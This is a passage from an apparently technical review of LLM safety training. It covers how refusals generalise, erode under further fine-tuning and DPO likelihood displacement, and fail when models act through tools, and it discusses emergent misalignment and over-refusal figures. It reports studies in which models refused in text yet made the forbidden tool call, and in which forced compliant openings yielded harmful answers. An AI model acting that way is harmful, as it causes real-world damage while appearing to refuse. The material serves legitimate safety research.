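The model trained on prompt-specific answers scored much lower, but this doesn't show that it generalised worse. A harmful request has many possible safe answers, and ROUGE-L gives a high score only to wording close to the target.

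Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients of the output layer for four harmful prompts, starting from the same model each time:

| Target response | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Prompt-specific answer | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

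If the loss is the usual average per token, the model gives a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a token of a prompt-specific answer. Fixed refusals therefore require a much larger change in the model's output. The fixed explanation falls in between, which suggests that a fixed response still works largely as a template even when it includes reasons. The comparison covers one layer and very few prompts, and differences in length could explain part of the gap.

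### Refusals after further fine-tuning

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after safety training. To see how this affects refusals, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. For the harmful prompts, they compared training on stock refusals, an instruction-tuned model's usual responses, and explanations of why each request was harmful. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that got a harmful reply.

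| Model | Safety responses | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49% | 75% |
| | Usual responses | 47% | 64% |
| | Explanations | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 24% | 87% |
| | Usual responses | 18% | 73% |
| | Explanations | 11% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 42% | 80% |
| | Usual responses | 38% | 69% |
| | Explanations | 35% | 61% |

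The models trained on explanations gave the fewest harmful replies at both stages, but they didn't always keep more of their safety. On Qwen, their rate of harmful replies rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 for the models trained on stock refusals, so they finished ahead because they had started with a lower rate. The clearest evidence of better retention comes from a test in which Llama-3-8B continued training on 7,473 maths problems. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 61% to 16% in the version trained on stock refusals, and from 68% to 34% in the version trained on explanations.

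None of the later data trained the models to answer harmful requests, but under the kernel account, training on ordinary answers can lower the refusal margin on harmful prompts. Preference training did not prevent the loss of refusals either. A Mistral model trained with DPO gave harmful replies to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts before further fine-tuning and to 75% afterward.

Zhang and colleagues propose that refusals are easy to overwrite when the original model assigns them low probability. They measure this improbability with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Within each combination of model and dataset, higher perplexity correlated with a larger loss of safety, at 0.49 to 0.67. Across all combinations the correlation was 0.28, so perplexity predicts safety loss only weakly when comparing different kinds of model and response.

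### Refusal sentences, explanations and varied wording

Kim and Kim varied the responses to 256 harmful prompts more systematically, and trained each version together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. These are the shares of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered:

| Response in the safety data | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
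| Refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Refusal at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusals, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic explanation | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
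| Explanation naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

"Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet training on it caused almost as much over-refusal as training on a real one. The phrase appeared only in the safety data, so the model could learn to produce it for anything resembling a harmful prompt and then continue with a warning. Training on the unrelated sentence revealed the same shortcut. Explanations that named the requested action reduced over-refusal the most, probably because they gave different prompts different targets. They also led to slightly more harmful answers than generic explanations did.

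Attaching a stock refusal to one word can also make a model answer fewer harmless prompts that don't contain that word. In Kim and Kim's keyword experiment, the model answered 88% of harmless "shoot" prompts before refusals were attached to "shoot" and 72% afterwards. The share of harmless "money" prompts it answered also fell, from 60% to 42%, and it fell by as much when the refusals were attached to "drug", "kill" or "steal" instead. These figures are approximate because there were only 50 prompts per word.

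The benefit of explanations didn't appear in Zhang and colleagues' over-refusal test. Llama-3-8B refused 9.2% of harmless XSTest prompts after training on stock refusals and 9.6% after training on explanations. Harmful prompts made up 10% of Zhang and colleagues' training data and 20% of Kim and Kim's. The larger share of ordinary instructions may already have kept over-refusal low, so explanations had little room to reduce it further.

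Kim and Kim also found the effect without fine-tuning. They put example conversations, two of them about safety, in the prompt of a base Llama model. The model answered 52% of the XSTest prompts when those two contained refusal sentences as well as explanations, and 81% when they contained only explanations. The weights did not change, so the tangent kernel cannot explain this result. Part of the effect of stock refusals may come from models' tendency to continue any repeated pattern.

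Varied openings also change the geometry of the training update. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the gradient of the first token's loss with respect to the last layer's activation:

$$g = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_r,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, $w_v$ is its output vector, and $r$ is the target token. If every refusal begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same term $-w_r$. Labunets measures the concentration with stable rank, a matrix's total squared size divided by its squared size along its strongest direction. For the list of target tokens, it equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common one. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if eight openings are equally common, it is 8.

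Labunets then trained copies of a small OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. With more varied openings, the change in activations covered more directions, and removing a single refusal direction lowered the refusal rate less. It isn't known whether this holds for larger models or more realistic data.

The experiment did not measure generalisation to unseen prompts. According to the kernel account, varied openings could weaken this generalisation, because the training examples no longer all push in the same direction. Kim and Kim's result suggests that the weakening can be small, since 15 varied refusals reduced over-refusal without increasing harmful answers on either test set.

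### Imitation, reasoning and preference training compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three base models: ordinary imitation, imitation of responses preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation of the preferred response with a penalty on the rejected one. The table gives the share of unsafe replies on WildJailbreak and on StrongREJECT, another set of mostly disguised harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

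| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56% | 66% | 6% |
| | Imitation | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| | With reasoning | 45% | 7% | 43% |
| | ORPO | 22% | 1% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59% | 72% | 0.4% |
| | Imitation | 44% | 31% | 36% |
| | With reasoning | 39% | 8% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3% | 0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51% | 33% | 17% |
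| | Imitation | 35% | 7% | 62% |
| | With reasoning | 37% | 4% | 24% |
| | ORPO | 19% | 4% | 32% |

ORPO did best on WildJailbreak by a wide margin and refused fewer harmless prompts than ordinary imitation. But some of its advantage could come from additional safety data. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, with preferred and rejected responses, while the imitation methods used 4,000 BeaverTails prompts and 16,000 ordinary instructions.

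Nguyen and colleagues identified refusals of harmless prompts with a keyword filter, which could miss some, so Gemma's 0.8% refusal rate after training with reasoning may be too low. Repeated runs can also give different results. When the researchers tested the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

They argue that safe training should have three properties: refusal should not depend on a few components of the network, steering a model towards safety should not damage its other abilities, and small local edits should be able to correct the model's behaviour. None of the methods achieved all three. For example, adding a refusal direction to Llama's activations reduced its accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions from 36% to 17% when it had been trained by ordinary imitation, and from 29% to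 12% when it had been trained with ORPO. Gemma's accuracy stayed almost the same under similar steering, so whether steering damages other abilities depends on the model as well as the training method.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, but their results don't show that the three properties are incompatible. Their case against training with reasoning rests partly on the resources needed to generate the reasoning, which aren't one of the three properties. They also didn't test preference training on responses with reasoning, which might combine the advantages of both methods.

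### How preference training can make refusals rarer

Preference training compares two responses, and it can succeed at this while making both less likely. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 5, the bracket rises by 3. The loss improves exactly as it would if the preferred response had gained 3 and the rejected one had stayed the same.

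In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and they show that these responses can mean the opposite of the preferred one.

Training a model to favour one refusal over another can make it more likely to comply. Suppose a model replies "I can't", "I won't" or "Sure" with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the logits of these replies depend on a single activation with weights of 1, 2 and −2. A developer trains the model to prefer "I can't" to "I won't", updating only the layers that produce the activation. The gradient of the difference between those two logits with respect to the activation is 1 − 2 = −1, so a step of size 1 lowers the activation by 1. The three logits change by −1, −2 and +2, and the probabilities become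 22%, 4% and 74%. "I can't" is now more likely relative to "I won't", but the most likely reply is "Sure".

The two refusals have similar output weights, so the direction that separates them has little to do with refusing. Razin and colleagues capture this kind of similarity for longer responses with a score based on the model's final-layer activations:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k\Big\rVert^2.$$

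Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the activations that predict the $k$th token of the preferred and rejected responses. A high score predicts displacement.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, DPO training intended to strengthen refusals reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the preference pairs with the highest CHES scores from the training data made this drop smaller.

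When the preference pair consists of a refusal and a compliant answer, the bracketed term in the DPO loss is exactly the change in the refusal margin. Training pushes this margin up, but both responses can lose probability to a third, such as a harmful answer in different words. A rising margin on the training pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the model refuses more often, even on the same prompts.

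Later work offers several remedies for displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of distance from the original model that underlies the DPO loss, to avoid driving both responses' probabilities towards zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability falls sharply. With the regularisation it adds, the preferred responses kept a similar probability throughout DPO training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) separately treats pairs that the model barely distinguishes. It also notes that several research groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity differently. ORPO did well in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, but its imitation term directly rewards the preferred response, so its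 results do not show that DPO would be equally safe.

### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 some 20 tokens later.

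Bach and colleagues attribute this to how gradients build up in text generation. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive signals from many parts of the loss, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context.

A simpler explanation, based on the error term, is that a pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so training mostly has to teach it to begin one. Suppose the model gives "I'm" a probability of 2% at the start of its reply to a harmful request, but gives "can't" 90% after "I'm sorry, but I". The error on the target token is then 0.98 at the first position and 0.10 at the later one.

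Refusal depends heavily on how the reply starts. If an unseen prompt is only weakly similar to the training data, the model may begin with a compliant phrase. Standard refusal data contains no replies that begin to comply and then refuse, so the model has had little training in switching to a refusal partway through. When Bach and colleagues forced replies to begin with compliant words, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 47.5% of the time. They reduced this to 0.2% by penalising, at every position, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%.

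They interpret these "base-favoured" tokens as signs of incomplete safety training. But probabilities add up to 1, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and those are base-favoured by definition. The tokens were also most numerous at the start of the response, where training had changed the model most, and many were punctuation or formatting. The penalty clearly works, but the number of base-favoured tokens is a poor measure of how much safety training remains.

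Developers can also train a model to recover after starting a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' version of this approach reduced harmful answers after a forced opening from 23.0% to 0.8%, and Bach and colleagues' own training method reduced them to 0.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues used the approach with explanations on Llama-3-8B, harmful replies to ordinary AdvBench prompts rose from 35% to 64%. They suggest that putting unsafe text before the safe response can teach a model to produce the unsafe text too.

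### Training on reasons and policies

If a model learns why a request is harmful, it might apply the same reason to requests that look different. Zhang and colleagues describe several 2025 attempts to achieve this. RATIONAL trains models to reason before giving a safe response, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* bases the reasoning on written guidelines, and a third method makes refusals harder to remove by adding fuller justifications to them.

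Nguyen and colleagues' results give this idea mixed support. Compared with ordinary imitation, adding reasoning reduced unsafe replies on StrongREJECT from 34% to 7% for Llama and from 31% to 8% for Gemma. On WildJailbreak, Llama and Gemma improved by only 3 and 6 percentage points, and Qwen did not improve. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the training data, so the models may have learned GPT-4o's style as well as its judgements. Adding reasoning also appears to have lowered Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which was 40–44%, compared with 53–55% after ordinary imitation.

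Training on explanations can also make highly specific harmful replies more common. When Zhang and colleagues rated how useful Llama-3-8B's replies would be to an attacker, the model trained on explanations gave fewer replies with at least moderately specific harmful detail than the one trained on stock refusals (20.8% against 23.5%), but more with highly specific detail (5.2% against 4.0%). None of the replies that the judge classified as refusals contained such detail, so it came from the replies that still complied.

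Reasoning about unrelated subjects may help too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The model learned from a frozen copy of itself that could see a hint about the trick. Some models then had safety training on 2,500 harmful and 2,500 sensitive but harmless requests, none of which were disguised. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the first three columns giving the share of replies that a judge rated unsafe or controversial:

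| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 83% | 56% | 4.8% |
| Trick questions | 50% | 72% | 55% | 4.4% |
| Safety | 38% | 83% | 52% | 7.6% |
| Trick questions, then safety | 25% | 73% | 46% | 8.4% |

Safety training alone had no effect on WildJailbreak, while the trick questions reduced unsafe replies by 11 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, the trick questions reduced the unsafe reply rate from 82% to 64% on WildJailbreak but left it almost unchanged on Strata-Sword.

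Wang, Xu and colleagues also derive a condition for this kind of transfer. In a simplified linear model, let $D$ be the average change in the model's representation when someone disguises a harmful request without changing its meaning. Then

$$D \le \rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{E}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right].$$

$\rho$ is the size of the change in surface form, and the angle $\alpha$ measures how far that change lies outside the variations covered by the trick questions. $E$ is the error in recovering the meaning of those questions, $\kappa$ and $\mu$ describe how varied their form and meaning are, and $L$ is the model's sensitivity to variations that the questions do not cover. If $\alpha$ is zero, learning to recover the meaning of the trick questions also limits the effect of the disguise. If $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, the first term is zero and the training does not guarantee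 any limit on that effect.

Wang, Xu and colleagues did not measure these quantities, so the theorem cannot predict which disguises will work. They also changed the questions and the training method together, without a comparison that used the same method on ordinary questions. About 1% of the trick questions were related to safety, and the researchers did not repeat the training without these.

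## Safety behaviour on tasks the model was not trained on

The refusal training described so far teaches a model what to write in reply to a request. An agent is a model that can also act by using tools, such as functions that search a database, send a payment or change a file. The model writes a structured tool call, software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step.

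When a model uses tools, harm can come from a sequence of actions that are each harmless. Looking up a customer's address and emailing a file to a supplier are both routine, but doing one after the other can leak personal data. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences. The refusal margin could be correctly negative at every step of such a task, so the model would never refuse. By the later steps, the input also consists largely of records, web pages and earlier calls, unlike the short requests in refusal data. If the kernel similarity between this input and that data is close to zero, refusal training has almost no effect on how the model responds, and it presumably continues the task.

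### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version for a model with tools. They checked the tool calls against 20 fixed rules, such as one against requesting protected data. The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it made an unsafe call when given tools for the requests it refused in chat. The third column averages over three kinds of system prompt, two of which have their own columns.

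| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all system prompts | Unsafe call, neutral prompt | Unsafe call, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe calls. Command R's low rate is misleading, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. The tool versions of the requests also name particular tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the presence of tools.

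Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the request itself unchanged and moved from chat to tool use in stages. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and eight models. These are the refusal rates for four of them:

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to call the tool |
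|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Showing it the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, even though the prompt still asked for a reply in prose. Telling it to act lowered them further. A judge model scored the first two conditions, while a program checked the others for the relevant tool calls. A model that gave harmful advice in prose while tools were visible would presumably count as refusing, so the refusal rates in the third column may be too high.

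The models still represented harm when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from chat prompts, and it ranked a harmful tool prompt above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often when they had tools. Tool use therefore seems to weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing more than it weakens the detection itself.

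Gupta and colleagues similarly found that lower activation along a refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models. Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

The error term in the one-step formula suggests a possible reason. Suppose a model starting a chat reply to a harmful request gives "I'm" a probability of 40%, "Sure" 60%, and the marker that opens a tool call almost zero. If only the last layer trains, a step of refusal training raises the logit of "I'm" in proportion to 0.6 and lowers that of "Sure" by the same amount, but hardly changes the marker's. On a similar prompt with tools, the step therefore raises the logit of refusal relative to the tool call by only half as much as relative to a compliant answer in prose. Training in tool use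 could widen this difference, because it rewards tool calls on many harmless tasks. Neither study tested this, and Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage of training causes the difference.

More capable models also have this problem. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and all six sometimes refused in their text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt contained safety instructions, which is about 5% if the count covers all of the roughly 4,500 harmful runs with those instructions. The tests mostly used adversarial scenarios, so these totals do not describe ordinary use.

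The text score used only the final message, after all tool calls. In some of these cases, the model could therefore have opened sensitive records and then declined to share them. That is less harmful than disclosing the records, but if the tool sent money, a refusal in the final message would come too late to stop the transfer.

Results from 2025 also showed low refusal rates among agents. In *SafeArena* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful web tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B refused almost none, though the study did not compare these rates with refusals in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the model had refused in chat. People had reworded the requests for the agent, so the new wording may explain part of the difference.

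### Why safe behaviour may be harder to extend to new tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training methods may not be enough, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the ordinary way does. They prove a version of this for a linear system, whose state $x_t$ is a list of numbers that changes according to

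$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The penalty at each step is $x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t$. The matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting how heavily each part of the state is penalised for being away from zero, while $R$, which sets the penalty for acting, is the same for every task.

The best action $u_t$ is a matrix $K$, which depends on the task's $Q$, times the current state $x_t$, so $u_t = K(Q)\,x_t$. An ordinary agent minimises the expected cost under random disturbances, and a safe agent minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Generalising to a new task means finding the right $K$ for a new $Q$.

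Slutzky and colleagues compare the two maps from $Q$ to $K$ by their Lipschitz constants. A map's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Their theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\,\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is largest when $A$ and $B$ have their strongest effects in the direction where acting is cheapest. The proof assumes that the system settles quickly without any control, that the matrices are symmetric and commute, and a mild regularity condition.

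A one-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. Let $A=0.1$ and $B=D=R=1$, so that a task is a single number $q$ between 0 and 1. Working out the best $K$ for each kind of agent gives:

| Task $q$ | Ordinary $K$ | Safe $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.008 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

The safe $K$ falls steeply until it cancels the system's tendency to carry a disturbance forward, then stops changing. At its steepest, it changes 11 times as fast as the ordinary $K$. The theorem guarantees a ratio of only 1.7 in this case, and it would not guarantee any difference if $A$ were above one sixth. In simulations of larger systems, Slutzky and colleagues consistently found a higher constant for the safe map, even when the assumptions did not hold.

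The example also shows why a Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The safe $K$ doesn't change across 91% of the possible tasks, so it is easier to learn there than the ordinary $K$. The theorem concerns only the steepest part of each map, and Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier literature to connect steepness to generalisation.

Steep maps and XSTest's pairs are both hard for kernel regression because similar inputs need very different outputs. The argument is weaker for a safety rule that is the same in every task, such as never deleting a record without asking.

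### The three experiments

In each experiment, Slutzky and colleagues trained one student to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. For the linear system and the quadcopter (a small simulated aircraft with four rotors), the table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For the customer-management tasks, it gives the percentage of actions that differed from the teacher's.

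| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| | Ordinary | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids marked regions | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| | Ordinary | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| | Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The linear system had ten dimensions, and the students trained on 800 tasks. The gap remained when other students learned the map from $Q$ to $K$ directly from 64,000 tasks, with errors of 13% for the safe map and 0.1% for the ordinary one. Some of the safe map's error could be numerical, because the researchers computed each safe $K$ with an approximate search. Students could easily memorise any resulting irregularities in the training tasks but could not predict them for new tasks.

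The quadcopter students learned to fly to 30 target positions and were tested on 10 others. On the new targets, students of the safe teachers made errors about six and eight times as large as students of the ordinary teacher, though still below 2%. These errors measure how closely the students imitated their teachers, so they do not show how often the aircraft entered a marked region.

The customer-management experiment most closely resembles how language model agents are used in practice. The teacher was GPT-5.2, and the student was a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The student learned from the teacher's actions on 24 types of task, such as creating an account with a given name and email address, and was tested on six other types. The safe teacher followed seven rules, most of which required it to warn the user, for instance before saving personal information or entering a phone number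 with the wrong number of digits. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from the examples.

On new types of task, the safe student's error rose by 9.5 percentage points and the ordinary student's by 1.2, but the scoring may exaggerate this difference. A warning is a free-text message, and a student that gave the right warning in different words would count as wrong. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 324 more actions than the ordinary teacher's, about 12% of its total. Many of these were presumably warnings, so differences in wording could account for much of the gap.

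Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. They suggest learning representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between the two. Their experiments cover only imitation, and they acknowledge that agents can also learn safety by interacting with an environment.

### Robot plans that stayed safe on new problems

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write safe plans for robots. The safety constraints apply to the whole plan. In the block-stacking domain, for example, the robot must position a supporting block before the blocks that rest on it. The models first imitated 500 correct plans in each of four domains. They then wrote their own plans for 500 more problems per domain, and a program checked every step. A plan that broke a safety constraint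 always received a lower reward than one that was safe but failed to reach its goal.

The table gives results on 50 new problems per domain. In the fourth domain, tightening nuts in a safe order, the checker recorded no safety violations at any stage.

| Model | Domain | Violations before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Successful plans, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
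| Qwen3-14B | Stacking blocks | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2%, 88% |
| | Ferrying cars | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0%, 96% |
| | Robot with two grippers | 46% | 4% | 2% | 2%, 98% |
| Llama-8B | Stacking blocks | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0%, 78% |
| | Ferrying cars | 0% | 16% | 4% | 0%, 88% |
| | Robot with two grippers | 16% | 8% | 2% | 0%, 82% |

Most of the plans behind the zeros before training were unreadable or contained an impossible action. They failed before they could break a safety constraint, so the zeros are not evidence of safety. The clearest improvement is Qwen's drop from 46% to 2% with the two-gripper robot. A difference of 2 percentage points is a single plan.

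The new problems had different starting arrangements and goals, but all four domains and their kinds of constraint were in the training data. The multi-domain result therefore shows that one model can handle several domains it has trained on. It does not show that safety transfers to a new domain, although Fan and colleagues call it cross-domain generalisation. The prompts also stated the constraints, unlike those given to the students in the customer-management experiment.

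Changing the format took the problems further from the training data, which used a formal planning language. When Fan and colleagues described the problems to Qwen in ordinary English, the average violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4%, and the share of successful plans fell from 95.5% to 84%.

### Safety filters with unseen constraints

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained filters that take the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter estimates a value for each state $s$,

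$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\},$$

where $h(s)$ is negative if the robot is breaking the constraint and $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V$ is negative when every possible course of action eventually breaks the constraint. The filter can therefore reject an action that is harmless in itself but makes later harm unavoidable.

Transfer depended on which features of the task were new. In a task with three blocks, the robot always reached for the wrong block without a filter. With a filter that used camera images, it grasped the blocks in the right order in 80% of trials with the training colours, 82% with new colours, and 72% when both colours and shapes were new. With four blocks, new colours reduced the success rate from 64% to 44%.

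New objects caused more difficulty in a task where the robot had to avoid one object but could touch another. With familiar objects, it hit the forbidden one in 26% of trials and touched the permitted one in 74%. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished between them. Its image and language encoder had probably seen such objects in pretraining, but that was evidently not enough. The new constraints were also of the same types as in training (avoiding an object or grasping a particular one), and Tabbara and colleagues leave transfer to new types to future work.

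## Predicting where a trained behaviour will appear

Tabbara and colleagues found the limits of their safety filter by testing it after training, which is also how developers usually find out where a model's refusals have spread. If developers could forecast the spread before or during training, they could add examples for the prompts that training would otherwise miss. Several recent studies attempt such forecasts, mostly for harmful behaviours rather than refusals.

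### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had trained to write code with security flaws gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. Later researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

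Emergent misalignment can be used to test the same theory as refusal training because the kernel formula does not depend on which behaviour is trained. We can replace the refusal margin with the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one. But the kernel is then computed from the gradients of this new margin, so two prompts could be similar under the kernel for harmful advice and dissimilar under the kernel for refusal. A method that predicts emergent misalignment may therefore fail to predict refusals.

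### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would get harmful replies. They fine-tuned six chat models on four harmful datasets, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer harmfully.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activation in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. They then measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 100. Prompts further from the training data got less harmful replies in all twelve settings. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

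The method predicts individual prompts less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between single prompts. If that variation were independent and every group had exactly 20 prompts, a correlation of about −0.23 for individual prompts would produce −0.73 for the averages. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting, although many other layers showed the same trend.

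Distance may partly be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation, and open-ended prompts were closer to the three advice datasets. This cannot explain the results for insecure code, where open-ended prompts were not closer.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with two ways of making a model behave badly without changing its weights. Across four models, the average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 when the system prompt told the models to act evil, and +0.43 when the prompt contained eight examples of evil replies. We would expect this difference if distance approximates a kernel, because a kernel describes the effects of changing the weights.

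The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. The researchers rewrote datasets so that the same material appeared either as requests for advice or as programming tasks. The programming versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. The test questions were closer in form to the requests for advice.

### How activation distance differs from a tangent kernel

For one weight matrix and one token position, the contribution to the tangent kernel is

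$$k_W(x,x') = (h\cdot h')\,(\delta\cdot\delta'),$$

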